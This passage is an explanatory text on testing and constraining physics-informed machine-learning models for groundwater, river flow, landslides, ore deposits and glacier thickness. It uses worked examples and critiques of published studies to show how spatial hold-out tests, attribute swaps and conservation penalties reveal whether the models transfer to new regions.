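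The coding error was an accidental version of the same experiment. The network scored 0.69 at held-out wells when it was given the wrong wells' statistics of past levels and 0.80 when it was given the right ones, so it did use what those numbers meant. Correcting the environmental attributes raised the score only from 0.675 to 0.71. The team acknowledge that 108 wells may include too few examples of each rock and soil type to learn from. They also cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues in which random attributes worked at least as well as real ones in CAMELS basins. The same swap can be used to test hybrid models, in which a network sets a process model's parameters from the attributes.

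### Dropping the attributes

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, compared three LSTMs on 531 CAMELS basins. All three received the same 15 daily weather series. The first also received 27 physical attributes of each basin, the second the mean and standard deviation of each weather series, and the third nothing more. They trained each version five times on 1999–2008 and tested it on 1989–1999. For the held-out-basin test, they trained on 80% of the basins and predicted the other 20%, five times over.

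At basins used in training, the version with physical attributes matched the best published result, a median NSE of 0.797. The version with weather averages did almost as well, even though those averages add no data that the network did not already have. At held-out basins, both fell almost to the level of the network without constants, which scored about the same at new basins as at familiar ones. All three scored between 0.639 and 0.690. The version with physical attributes was still the best, so Heudorfer and colleagues recommend that practitioners keep using them, but most of the attributes' apparent benefit had come from helping the network recognise basins. Because the held-out basins were chosen at random, many probably had neighbours in training, and the attributes might help even less in a new region.

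### Changing an input and checking the sign

Physics sometimes determines the direction of a response even when its size is uncertain. Cutting down a forest generally increases the flow of a river, because trees return a lot of water to the air. Heudorfer's team picked 63 CAMELS basins where this effect should be clear, halved the forest cover in the inputs, lowered two related measures of vegetation by 18%, and reran the trained network at basins it had not seen. Predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average, which is the right direction. But the average alone is not enough to judge the network, because predicted flow fell in 43% of the basins and the rise was statistically significant in only two of the five training runs.

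In a similar check, the modeller adds, say, 3°C to every temperature in the record, leaves the rain unchanged, and compares the predicted yearly flow before and after. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a basin in a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. If the warming raises evaporation by 5%, or 30 mm, the flow drops by 7.5%. The 5% is only a guess, but without more rain or melting ice the flow should not rise over several years.

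A purely data-driven network could easily get the sign of a river's response to warming wrong. In snowy basins, warm spring days coincide with meltwater and high rivers, so a network may learn that warmer weather means more flow, apply this all year round, and predict extra flow without any extra rain or snow to supply it. The check needs basins where the correct sign is clear, which excludes those with shrinking glaciers. It also needs consistent inputs, since air that is 3°C warmer would not normally keep the same humidity. Getting the sign wrong in many basins is a good reason not to use the model for a warmer region, though getting it right does not show that the model is accurate.

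### What makes a baseline fair

A physics-informed model's score means little without a comparison. The most direct one is with the same network without the physics, given the same inputs and tuned with as much effort. If the inputs differ, the gain may come from them. Heudorfer's groundwater networks slightly outscored published models trained on one well at a time, but the networks also had humidity and the seasonal curve as inputs, and the team declined to call the comparison a strict benchmark.

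Tuning also has to use the same kind of split as the final test. In Peru, the nearest-neighbour model performed best with k = 27 under random folds and k = 241 under spatial folds. The lower setting bases each prediction on a few very similar sites, which helps only when the training data includes such sites. The scoring method can also change the result. The published LSTM benchmark for CAMELS was a median NSE of 0.821, calculated by averaging the flows of ten trained networks before scoring them. Heudorfer's team got 0.797 when they scored the networks separately.

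Two further baselines are easy to run and often do nearly as well as more complex models. The first is the physical model alone, such as the slope formula in Colorado, which shows whether the network adds anything. The second is a simple statistical model. In Peru, logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, performed about as well on spatial folds as far more complex models. Ploton's team learned the most from a model with no inputs and another with only coordinates.

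### Reading one claim closely

Kriuk (2026), in *Korzhinskii-Net*, reports that using physics greatly improved predictions of where ore lies underground. Across six Russian ore provinces, the model averaged a PR-AUC of 0.708, against 0.235 for the best of seven standard methods. It had the highest score in every province.

The network takes a position in a vertical slice through the crust and returns the temperature, pressure and amount of dissolved metal there. Training penalises it for violating equations for fluid flow, heat transport and the reaction that deposits metal. Known deposits raise the predicted ore, and barren points lower it. Public data on faults, earthquakes, rock contacts and deep intrusions serve as proxies for conditions underground, and they influence the conditions at the edges of the slice and the pattern at the surface.

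Kriuk trained the network separately for each province. Its only inputs are coordinates within one province's slice, so the weights learned at Udokan, a copper province, cannot be used to find gold in the Urals. Kriuk split each province's deposits at random into five folds, so the network was tested on held-out deposits from the same province as its training deposits. The barren points came from a ring that left out the ground closest to each deposit, so closeness to a training deposit could help the network tell held-out deposits from barren points. At Berezovskoye, which has the most deposits (95), the network's PR-AUC was 1.000, and a perfect score on real geological data is a reason to check for leakage.

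The comparison was also uneven. Kriuk switched off the proxy features for the seven standard methods, describing this as removing an informational advantage, but the network kept the proxies in its loss and boundary conditions. The seven methods scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while guessing would average about 0.13 across these provinces, so they may have had too little information to predict well.

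The proxies do not explain the whole gap, though. Without them the network still scored 0.547, more than twice the score of the best standard method. When Kriuk removed the physics equations instead, it scored 0.171. The equations seem to help rank the ground around known deposits within a province that prospectors have already explored. The evidence is weaker in the two provinces with eight and nine deposits, where each fold tests only one or two deposits.

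None of this measures performance in a new province. The choice of provinces further weakens the claim, because Kriuk replaced Norilsk, Pechenga and Mirny with provinces that had fuller catalogues of deposits. This made five-fold testing possible, and the headline score fell from 0.885, so the change was probably not meant to make the model look better. But the benchmark now consists of well-explored provinces, and a target region is usually poorly explored. Kriuk expects the method to carry over to other provinces, but also calls its performance in unfamiliar geology an open question. One test would be to train the model in each province on only the equations and the public data, without the known deposits, and then check its predictions against those deposits. The published ablations remove the equations and the proxies but never the deposits.

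### A short checklist

- Name the target region and choose the held-out regions before training anything. Keep one region unopened until the end.
- Hold out regions that are as far from the training data, and as different in climate and geology, as the target is.
- Tune on the same kind of split as the final test.
- Report each held-out region separately, with its number of labels.
- Retrain with random numbers in place of the site attributes, and again with no attributes.
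- Change an input whose effect has a known direction, and count the sites that respond the wrong way.
- Give every baseline the same inputs, and include the network without physics, the physics without the network, and a simple regression.

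## Choosing a law that holds in the new region

A modeller has to choose a constraint before testing whether it helps in held-out regions. The rule that runoff cannot exceed rain was useful in a dry, high basin but harmful below a melting glacier. Physical knowledge ranges from laws that hold everywhere to formulas fitted to a few dozen soil samples, and each kind fails differently.

### From firm laws to loose rules

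| Kind of knowledge | Example | What it rules out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of mass or energy | A river cannot carry away more water than its basin received or had in store | Water or heat from nowhere | The model omits a source or a store, or the data contain errors |
| Differential equations | Equations for groundwater flow or for heat in rock | Patterns in space and time that break the equation | Nobody knows the coefficients, or the equation holds only at a smaller scale |
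| Empirical formulas | Soil strength calculated from clay content | Values off the fitted curve | The new region differs from the places behind the fit |
| Direction-only rules | Wetter soil never lowers landslide risk | Responses with the wrong sign | The response reverses somewhere, or the spurious correlation doesn't break the rule |

Conservation laws are the most likely to hold in a new region, and they can put useful limits on predictions. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 0.33 megajoules, so a square metre of glacier that absorbs 10 megajoules in a day can lose at most about 30 kilograms of ice, or 30 mm of water. But the constraint is correct only if the modeller has counted every source, sink and store. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, give the example of a pendulum with friction. Neural networks that keep total energy constant by construction cannot reproduce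 its slowing, because the pendulum loses energy as heat.

Differential equations rule out much more, but they need the right coefficients. In the earlier aquifer example, an equation determined the water level between two wells only if the rock was uniform. An equation that holds at one scale may also fail at another. One that describes water seeping through a column of soil in a laboratory may not describe a whole hillside, where much of the water runs through cracks and old root channels.

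Empirical formulas are closer to proxies than to physical laws. Pei and Qiu needed the friction angle of soil across the Colorado Front Range, but it had not been measured everywhere. They calculated it from mapped clay content, using a curve they had fitted to 82 published samples from slope failures. Clay content explained about half of the variation in those samples (R² = 0.49), so the calculated angle can be far from the true value at any one site.

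A direction-only rule sets whether a response rises or falls with an input and leaves the size of the change to the data. *Data-driven landslide nowcasting at the global scale* (Stanley, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of such rules, called monotonic constraints, in LHASA 2, a NASA system that maps landslide hazard in near real time. The model is a sequence of 300 small decision trees, not a neural network. Each tree splits the data at thresholds, such as soil wetness above or below 0.8. If the rule is that wetter soil never lowers the risk, the training program rejects any split that would give the wetter side a lower risk. The model was trained on landslides from 2015 to 2018 and tested on 2019 and 2020. At the same rate of false alarms, it was twice as likely as its predecessor to predict a recorded landslide. However, it also had more data and more inputs, so the comparison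 doesn't show how much the rules contributed. The test also held out years rather than regions, so it didn't measure how well the model works in a new region.

A model that obeys a firm physical rule may still break a looser one. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physics tests for hydrological models, includes a case study of a published flood-forecasting LSTM run on artificial weather. The LSTM's total runoff was 0.34 of the rain, within the allowed range of 0.12 to 1.05. But when the testers added 120 mm of rain, later daily runoff fell 0.18 mm below the run without the extra rain, which is the wrong direction. The LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that apply to a model that outputs only runoff. Another 26 tests needed quantities it doesn't output, such as evaporation, so they could not show whether it conserves water.

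### Three questions to ask of a candidate law

Whether a law holds can depend on the timescale and the place. The rule that runoff cannot exceed rain is false for a single day, because rivers keep flowing in dry weather. A network constrained by it daily would predict no flow on days without rain. Over several years, the change in stored water is usually small compared with the total rain, so the rule works well for most basins. It can still fail where groundwater flows in from a neighbouring valley.

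**Does the target region have measurements of its inputs?** Rain is the main input to LHASA 2, and satellites estimate it almost everywhere. But Stanley's team report that the model missed the landslides of February 2019 in Rio de Janeiro because the satellite product showed no heavy rain there, so the error came from the rainfall data rather than the rule about rain. Satellites can miss short, intense downpours if none passes overhead at the right time.

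**Does it contradict the spurious correlation?** In the toy landslide model, the score was aW + bE − 2, where W was wetness and E elevation, and every pair of weights with a + b = 4 fitted the training data. The rule that wetter soil never lowers the risk requires a ≥ 0. This excludes a = −1 and b = 5 but allows a = 0 and b = 4, which relies on elevation alone. The rule is true, and its input may be available, but it still allows the model to rely on the spurious correlation. A modeller can check for this problem without labels from the target region. They can train the network without the constraint, run it on the target region's inputs and count how many predictions break the law. If few do, imposing the law will change little.

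### A network that cannot create water

Conservation of mass is the natural test case, because hydrologists have argued over it for years and a version of the LSTM enforces it exactly. Nothing in an ordinary LSTM ties the contents of its memory to the amount of rain. In the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM), each memory cell stores water, measured in millimetres. Temperature, sunlight, humidity and basin attributes can influence only how the network distributes the water.

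Suppose a network has two stores, which hold 10 mm and 20 mm, and 6 mm of rain falls.

1. A redistribution matrix moves water between the stores. Each of its columns contains shares that sum to 1, so no water appears or disappears. If it moves a tenth of the first store into the second, they hold 9 mm and 21 mm.
2. The input gate divides the rain between the stores, again with shares that sum to 1. Shares of two thirds and one third bring the stores to 13 mm and 23 mm.
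3. The output gate sets a fraction between 0 and 1 for each store, and that fraction leaves. Fractions of 0.2 and 0.1 release 2.6 mm and 2.3 mm, or 4.9 mm in all.
4. The remainder, 10.4 mm and 20.7 mm, stays for the next day.

The network started with 30 mm in store and 6 mm of rain, and it ends with 31.1 mm in store and 4.9 mm released, so the total is 36 mm before and after. Hoedt's team prove that after any number of steps, the water in store equals the initial store plus all the rain minus everything released. No store can therefore hold more than the initial water plus all the rain so far.

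Rivers carry only part of the rain, because much of it evaporates or sinks into deep rock. The MC-LSTM handles this by leaving the water in some of its cells out of the predicted river flow. It therefore allows water to leave the basin unobserved, but not to enter except as rain or snow.

When a conservation law holds exactly, building it into a network helps the network extrapolate. Hoedt's team trained LSTMs and MC-LSTMs, which are LSTMs modified to conserve mass, to add two marked numbers in a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 0.5. The squared error was 0.004 for the MC-LSTM and 0.008 for the LSTM. When they tested the same networks on numbers up to ten times larger, the error was 0.8 for the MC-LSTM and 21.4 for the LSTM.

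On real rivers the result was closer. Hoedt's team trained both networks on ten years of records from 447 CAMELS basins and tested them on other years in the same basins. The LSTM had a higher median NSE, 0.763 against 0.744 for the MC-LSTM. The MC-LSTM did slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7% compared with 15.7% for the LSTM. In one basin, four of the MC-LSTM's stores together closely followed an established model's estimate of the snowpack, although the network had received no snow data.

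### What closing the water balance costs

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested why an unconstrained LSTM might do better than models that conserve water. Rainfall and flow records contain errors, so the recorded water balance may not close even though the real one does. A model that conserves water must still try to reconcile these inconsistent records.

Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a wet mountain basin and 900 mm runs off, but the rainfall map, drawn mostly from gauges in the valleys, shows only 800 mm. A mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) can send at most 800 mm to the river, and training cannot close the 100 mm gap. An LSTM without this constraint can learn that runoff here is 1.125 times the mapped rainfall. Overestimated rainfall does less harm, because the MC-LSTM can send the surplus to its hidden sink.

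Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested Beven's idea on 531 CAMELS basins with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree. They compared the two networks with the Sacramento model, a conventional model that also conserves water, which they calibrated separately for each basin. These are the median NSE scores on years outside the training period.

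| Model | Conserves water | Daymet rainfall | NLDAS rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MC-LSTM | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento model | Yes | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Frame's team conclude that strict closure generally harms prediction, but the harm is small. The difference is 0.01 with Daymet, which is within the margin of error, and there is none with NLDAS. With Daymet, the LSTM had the better KGE in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208, but with NLDAS the MC-LSTM was better in 282 and the LSTM in 249. The LSTM's simulated flow carried more information about the observed flow with both datasets (0.40 to 0.37 with Daymet and 0.39 to 0.37 with NLDAS).

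Closure also explains very little of the Sacramento model's lower score. With Daymet, conserving water lowered the neural network's score by 0.01, while the Sacramento model scored a further 0.11 lower. Frame's team blame the conventional equations that describe how water moves between stores, which they think do not scale up well to whole basins. The comparison can't isolate the effect of those equations, because the networks also learned from hundreds of basins at once, while the Sacramento model was fitted to one at a time. Still, it suggests that imposing detailed equations is riskier than imposing the water balance alone.

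There are several reasons not to drop the balance on this evidence, and the most relevant to a new region is that Frame's team trained and tested on the same basins. An LSTM that has learned to multiply recorded rain by 1.125 has learned to correct the errors of one rainfall map in one kind of terrain. In a region where the map is accurate, the same correction would produce more runoff than rain. The correction would then be a spurious correlation, which a test on the training basins couldn't reveal.

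Frame's team also accept that a constraint can improve prediction if it supplies information the data lack, and this is most likely in a region with few labels. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* (2023), a preprint, offers some support from networks trained on one CAMELS basin at a time. With three years of training data, the constraint made the results depend less on the random starting weights in 85% of basins. When the networks trained on the driest years and predicted the wettest, it helped in 67% of basins. However, both referees pointed out that LSTMs do best when they train on many basins together, and one suspected that the MC-LSTM did better only because the model it was compared with was poor. The results may not tell us much about large models, but they agree with the theory that a constraint helps most when data are scarce.

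Some uses need strict conservation regardless of its effect on the score. In a climate simulation, a model that lost 1% of its water each year would have about 37% left after a century.

A modeller can also loosen the water balance, which Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020) argue is sometimes necessary because of unobserved sources and sinks. The October 2025 preprint *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* adds a gate to a simple water-balance model so that water can enter or leave, as it might underground. The gate improved the fit, mainly in the timing and shape of the flow. But in the mountains of the western United States it added water, apparently compensating for the model's lack of snow processes. Such a correction could easily be wrong in a region with less snow.

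### A glacier in the basin

Suppose 1.0 unit of rain and snow falls on a basin in a year, 0.2 units evaporate, and a shrinking glacier releases 0.3 units of old ice as meltwater. The river carries 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 units. Mass is conserved, but the simplified rule that runoff cannot exceed precipitation (Q ≤ P) is false here because it ignores the change in water stored as ice.

As in the earlier glacier example, a network that obeys this rule cannot predict more than 1.0, however many labels it has. To get that close to the true value, it has to learn that nothing evaporates. If it shares its weights across basins, it may then also predict 1.0 for a nearby basin with the same weather but no ice, where the true runoff is 0.8. That error of 0.2 would be twice the error at the glacier, and a plot of the glacier basin's residuals would not show it.

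Adding meltwater M corrects the rule to Q ≤ P + M. The limit is then 1.3 units, which is high enough to allow the true value of 1.1 as well as evaporation. But the modeller now needs an estimate of M in the target region, for example from satellite measurements of how fast the ice surface is sinking. Without one, it is safer to apply Q ≤ P only to basins without glaciers, which maps can identify.

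### When the law needs something nobody has measured

Landslides depend heavily on what lies under the surface. Thin soil over rock fills with water faster than deep soil, and the standard slope-stability formula needs the soil's depth, strength and wetness. Stanley's team note that such formulas can be sensitive to small errors in these values. Schaller (2024) reproduces a report in which a referee called predicting soil thickness across a whole country "very challenging".

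Researchers usually estimate the missing quantity from a mapped variable, which can bring a proxy back in. Pei and Qiu calculated soil depth in Colorado from elevation alone, assuming that it decreases linearly from 1.5 m at the lowest point to 0.1 m at the highest. That is a reasonable guess for mountains with thin soils and bare rock at the top, but in a region where the high ground is a plateau with deep soil, it would put almost no soil there. The physical formula would still be correct, but its result would depend on elevation through a relationship that doesn't hold in that region.

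The Bern landslide model of Halter and colleagues had the same gap. Its soil depth was estimated from slope, curvature and relative height. In the field records, landslides started at a median depth of about 0.8 m in well-developed soils and about 0.5 m in poorly developed soils. Halter's team took the model's lower ratings for poorly developed soils as a sign that hidden soil conditions were limiting the model.

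One referee of Halter and colleagues' paper objected that the field teams had recorded soil only where slopes had failed. The records contain 258 landslides in poorly developed soils and 251 in well-developed ones. If poorly developed soils cover 20% of the slopes, they fail about four times as often as the others, and the model is wrong to rate them as safer. If they cover 80%, they fail about a quarter as often, and the model is right. Either case is consistent with the records. Without soil records for safe sites, it is also impossible to test whether adding soil data would improve the model. The other referee questioned the mixture of input maps, whose resolution ranged from 2 m to 1,000 m. The coarsest maps can show differences between districts but not between neighbouring slopes.

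In *Answers to Reviewer RC2* (2026), Halter's team accepted that the data could not show whether hidden variables would improve the model. They agreed that the paper's title, which said these variables limit performance, was misleading and promised to change it. They still argue that errors which follow soil type so consistently are unlikely to be random and point to a process the maps miss, though they call their physical explanations plausible but unproven. That seems fair, and missing soil data remains a likely cause of the model's lower scores outside Bern.

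A law can still be useful where its inputs are missing, if rough estimates of them reflect how the ground formed. Moon, Formetta and colleagues (2026), in *Deep critical zone controls on shallow landslides*, added simple approximations of the weathered rock beneath the soil to a model that links water flow to slope stability. Modellers had considered this rock too hard to include across a whole watershed. The model captured where and when shallow landslides happened and roughly how large they were. Before relying on a rough estimate in a new region, a modeller can vary it over its plausible range, say from 0.5 m to 1.5 m of soil, and see whether the ranking of dangerous slopes changes.

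## Adding the law as a penalty during training

The simplest way to use a physical law is to add a term to the loss:

loss = data error + λ × physics violation.

The data error compares predictions with labels, as before. The physics violation measures how far the predictions depart from the law and is zero when they satisfy it. The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalises a violation relative to a wrong prediction, and at λ = 0 the network trains on labels alone. This penalty is a soft constraint because the network's predictions can still break the law if they fit the labels well enough. The mass-conserving LSTM has a hard constraint because its architecture makes violations of mass conservation impossible.

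As with the runoff bound, a modeller can apply the penalty wherever the inputs exist, including a target region without labels.

### One training step

The toy landslide model illustrates the effect of the penalty term. It gives each slope a score of aW + bE − 2, where W is wetness and E is elevation. The two labelled examples are a high, wet slope that slid and a low, dry slope that held, and any weights with a + b = 4 fit them equally well. Suppose training has reached a = 1 and b = 3, so that the model relies mostly on elevation.

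The target region has two slopes without labels. They have the same soil and steepness, but one is low and wet and the other is high and dry. Water weakens soil and elevation in itself does not, so the wet slope should be at least as likely to fail. The violation is the probability at the dry slope minus the probability at the wet one, or zero if that difference is negative. With λ = 1, one step goes like this:

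1. At the two labelled slopes, the model gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the average data error is 0.13.
2. At the two unlabelled slopes, the program computes only the violation. The model gives 0.73 for the dry slope and 0.27 for the wet one, so the violation is 0.46 and the total loss is 0.59.
3. The program works out how the loss responds to each weight. Raising a or b lowers the data error at the same rate, 0.06 per unit, so the labels still favour neither. The violation falls by 0.20 per unit of a and rises by 0.20 per unit of b.
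4. With a step size of 1, a rises to 1.26 and b falls to 2.86. The violation is now 0.38.

Further training steps make a and b equal. Both unlabelled slopes then have the same probability, a little over 0.5, and the penalty has no further effect because the slopes are no longer in the wrong order. This is better than before, but a model that used only wetness would give 0.12 for the dry slope and 0.88 for the wet one. If both weights had started at zero, they would have stayed equal and the penalty would never have had any effect.

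Even so, this comparison excludes more models than the requirement that wetter soil never lowers the risk. That requirement allowed the model to use elevation alone (a = 0, b = 4). Comparing two sites also uses the fact that elevation exerts no force on the soil.

### Networks that solve an equation

The term "physics-informed neural network" (PINN) originally referred only to a network that solves a differential equation. Steidl, Bamber and Zhu (2025), in *Physics-aware machine learning for glacier ice thickness estimation*, credit the framework to a 2018 paper by Raissi and colleagues and the underlying idea to a 1998 paper.

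In the narrow aquifer from earlier, with uniform rock and steady flow, the water level h at distance x satisfies h″ = 0, so its slope never changes. The network takes x and returns h. Its data error is the squared error at the two wells, where the measured levels are 10 and 6 metres. The residual at a point is the amount by which the network's output fails the equation, which here is h″. The physics violation is the average squared residual over a set of points between the wells, called collocation points. If the network has no error at the wells and no residual anywhere between them, its output must be a straight line, which gives 8 metres halfway.

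The program computes h″ by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each of the network's simple operations in turn. For a network with a single unit, h = 3 tanh(2x), this gives h′ = 6(1 − tanh²(2x)), and a second pass gives h″. Training already uses the same algorithm to find how the loss changes with each weight, and here it is used to find how the output changes with the input, exactly and at any point, without a grid.

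A network of this kind can learn without labels. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, trained one on the equations for how soil deforms and yields. On 52 slopes with randomly varying soil, its stability estimates came within 2 to 3% of those from a standard engineering solver. This comparison measures how well the network solves the equations, not whether the equations and soil values suit a real hillside.

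Instead of solving an equation in this way, the landslide penalties below compare the network's predictions with the stability of each site, which is calculated from a formula before training starts.

### When a slope fails

The formula, called the infinite-slope model, treats the hillside as a layer of soil on an even slope so long that the forces on the uphill and downhill sides of any column of soil cancel. The factor of safety is the strength that holds the soil divided by the stress that pulls it downhill, and the slope fails when this ratio is below 1.

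A column of soil on a slope of angle β, with depth d and a width of one metre measured horizontally, weighs γd per metre along the hillside, where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil. Its sloping base is 1/cos β metres wide. The part of the weight that acts downhill is γd sin β, and dividing it by the width of the base gives a stress of γd sin β cos β. The part that presses on the base is γd cos β, which gives a stress of γd cos²β.

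If water fills the soil to a height h above the base and flows parallel to the slope, its pressure carries γ_w h cos²β of that load, where γ_w is the weight of water. Friction acts on the rest, in proportion to the tangent of the friction angle φ. Cohesion c, which includes the binding effect of roots, adds to the friction. So

factor of safety = [c + (γd − γ_w h) cos²β tan φ] / (γd sin β cos β).

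For a cohesion of 4 kPa, a friction angle of 33°, a soil weight of 18 kN per cubic metre, a depth of 1 m and a slope of 35°, the downhill stress is 8.46 kPa. When the soil is dry, friction contributes 7.84 kPa, the strength is 11.84 kPa, and the factor of safety is 1.40. When it is saturated, friction drops to 3.57 kPa, the strength to 7.57 kPa, and the factor of safety to 0.89. (Wet soil is heavier, but using 20 kN per cubic metre only raises this to 0.90.) The slope fails once water fills about the lowest 0.79 m. For earthquakes, engineers often also estimate the Newmark displacement, which is how far the soil slides during the shaking.

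Thin soil is much more stable in this formula because its cohesion stays the same while its weight decreases. At a depth of 0.5 m, the same saturated slope has a factor of safety of 1.37.

### The penalty in Colorado

Pei and Qiu calculated this factor for 1,138 debris flows and 212 slides in the Colorado Front Range. They assumed the soil was saturated everywhere and estimated its cohesion, between 0 and 8 kPa, from the satellite greenness index. Their safe sites were at least 100 m from any mapped landslide and had received more than 120 mm of rain in the storm, so rainfall alone could not explain why they held.

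Their penalty uses only the order of the sites. The program sorts each training batch from the highest factor of safety to the lowest, so the predicted landslide risk y should rise down the list. Wherever it drops from one site to the next, the drop counts as a violation:

violation = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ max(yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁, 0),

where n is the number of sites. Suppose four sites have factors of 1.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9, and the network gives them risks of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The only drop is 0.1, between the second and third sites, and the violation is 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

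Using only the order of the formula's values makes sense because the absolute values were unreliable. The cut-off that best separated landslides from safe sites was 1.11 in the mid-elevation forest and 1.82 in the Front Range fans. But a training batch can contain sites from both areas, in which case the penalty compares values that mean different things. A modeller could instead train the network to match the physical model's output as a soft target, but the network would also copy errors in the values.

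Pei and Qiu held out one ecoregion at a time and repeated the whole test five times. These are the AUC scores for λ = 0.5, the best weight they found.

| Held-out ecoregion | Landslides | Network alone | Formula alone | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front Range fans | 127 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| Foothill shrublands | 192 | 0.878 | 0.901 | 0.912 |
| Mid-elevation forest | 976 | 0.833 | 0.852 | 0.873 |
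| Subalpine forest | 27 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| Alpine zone | 28 | 0.580 | 0.779 | 0.819 |
| Average | | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Random split instead | | 0.932 | 0.885 | 0.905 |

Adding the penalty improved the network's score in every ecoregion and cut the average violation from 0.178 to 0.045. It also removed most of the false alarms in the steep western mountains. But about 70% of the average gain comes from the alpine zone, which has 28 landslides. Across the other four ecoregions, the network averages 0.86, the formula 0.88 and the network with the penalty 0.89.

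The labels and the network together added only 0.016 to what the formula achieved alone, and Pei and Qiu chose λ using the same ecoregions on which they report results. In a harder test, they trained on one ecoregion and tested on the others. The penalty raised the average AUC from 0.742 to 0.829, a larger gain than before, as theory predicts when labels are scarcer. However, the formula's average over the five ecoregions was 0.856. The test sets are not quite the same, but a modeller with labels from a single ecoregion would probably have done better with the formula alone.

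Pei and Qiu assume that soil gets thinner with height. This assumption improved the formula's results in the alpine zone, and the penalty trains the network to follow it. On a high plateau with deep soil, the network would then learn to classify dangerous ground as safe.

Better ranking also doesn't make the network's outputs usable as probabilities. With the penalty, the best cut-off on the output still ranged from 0.16 in the Front Range fans to 0.76 in the mid-elevation forest. Pei and Qiu used labels from each ecoregion to find these cut-offs. Without labels, a modeller can rank slopes by risk but can't tell which ones to evacuate.

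### Two gains in Gansu, and a weaker rule in the Himalaya

Cui, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics and Reliability-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Landslide Susceptibility Assessment*, used a similar approach for landslides triggered by rain in 2013 at Niang-niang-pa, in Gansu, China. Their physical model simulates rainwater soaking into the soil and calculates both a factor of safety and a probability of failure, which accounts for uncertainty in the soil's properties. On areas kept out of training, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

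A year later, Cui, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain in *A multi-objective physics-informed machine learning framework for landslide susceptibility mapping*, which used two penalties, one for each quantity, on rainfall landslides in the same province. The average AUC under spatial cross-validation rose from 0.870 to 0.882, and violations fell by 73%.

The starting points explain much of the difference. A network that scores 0.68 on unseen areas has probably learned a lot that doesn't transfer, and physics can correct some of it, while a network that scores 0.87 has less to correct. The starting points don't explain all of the difference, though, because the 2025 penalty reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs of sites by 28% and the 2026 penalties reduced it by only 9%.

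The choice of safe sites may explain some of the remaining difference. The 2026 method treats places without a recorded landslide as unknown and selects the reliably safe ones. This removes mislabelled sites, which helps any network. If the safe sites used for testing were also clearly safe, they would be easy to rank below landslide sites with or without physics. Explaining the difference properly would require testing both penalties on the same landslides, safe sites and held-out areas.

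The 73% cut in violations is a poor guide to accuracy. Pei and Qiu cut violations by a similar 75%, but their AUC rose by 0.067, more than five times as much. A network can break the law often without misranking many landslides, for instance when the violations occur only among safe sites.

A still looser rule showed no clear benefit in the Himalaya and neighbouring ranges. Kahn, Arjel and colleagues (2026), in *Which Site, and When*, used automatic differentiation to find how the predicted hazard responds to slope, and penalised the network only where the predicted hazard fell as the slope steepened. They held out blocks of about 100 km and compared each of 409 landslides only with nearby safe slopes. The network's AUC was 0.76, against 0.71 for a model that combines many small decision trees. The uncertainty range for the tree model ran from 0.65 to 0.77, so they did not claim that the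 network was better. For floods from glacial lakes, the tree model scored higher. They did not list the same network without the penalty among the models they compared, so we can't tell from the scores what effect the penalty had.

That rule would not have helped in Colorado either. The network there relied too heavily on slope, so a penalty for relying on it too little would rarely have applied.

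### Glaciers in Svalbard

Ice thickness is a good test of a penalty built on a differential equation, because satellites can observe a glacier's surface but not its bed. Steidl and colleagues trained one network for 1,465 glaciers in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Of its more than 3 million data points, only 27,554, on 65 glaciers, had thickness labels.

The law is conservation of mass. Ice 200 m thick that moves at 50 m a year carries 10,000 cubic metres a year through each metre of the glacier's width. If, over the next kilometre, the surface gains 1 m of ice a year that does not go into thickening the glacier, the flow there must be 11,000. In general,

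∇·(vH) = a,

where H is the thickness, v is the velocity averaged over depth, and a is the yearly gain of ice at the surface minus the yearly rise in thickness. The left side is the net outflow of ice from a point, which the program finds by automatic differentiation. Besides the data error and the squared violation of this equation, the loss penalises velocities outside a plausible range, abrupt changes in thickness, and negative thickness.

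Steidl and colleagues held out the thickness labels of seven well-mapped glaciers, one at a time, but still applied the physics there. The typical error was 30 m on glaciers with labels in the training data and 66 m on the held-out ones, where it ranged from 38 m to 124 m and was largest on the thickest glacier. On one thin glacier the average error was 94% of the measured thickness. Most predictions were too thin.

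Steidl and colleagues found that removing individual physical terms made predictions on real glaciers only slightly worse. The error on held-out glaciers rose by 3% on average without mass conservation and by 7.5% without the velocity limits. They never removed all the physical terms at once on the real glaciers, so the total contribution of the physics is unknown. In an artificial one-dimensional glacier with ten labels, the physics kept predictions closer to the truth where there were no labels, but the surface data in that test agreed perfectly with the law.

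They list several likely causes:

- The labels lie along radar tracks and are highly correlated, so there are far fewer independent measurements than points.
- The yearly gain of ice comes from a simple model that they did not calibrate for Svalbard, and an error there makes exact mass conservation impossible.
- The thickness measurements date from 2000 to 2017, but the velocities are from 2017 and 2018.
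- They set the weights on the five terms by hand, and think better weights would help most.
- The velocity has only upper and lower limits, and the model has no boundary conditions (values the solution must take at the edges), so many answers satisfy the physics.

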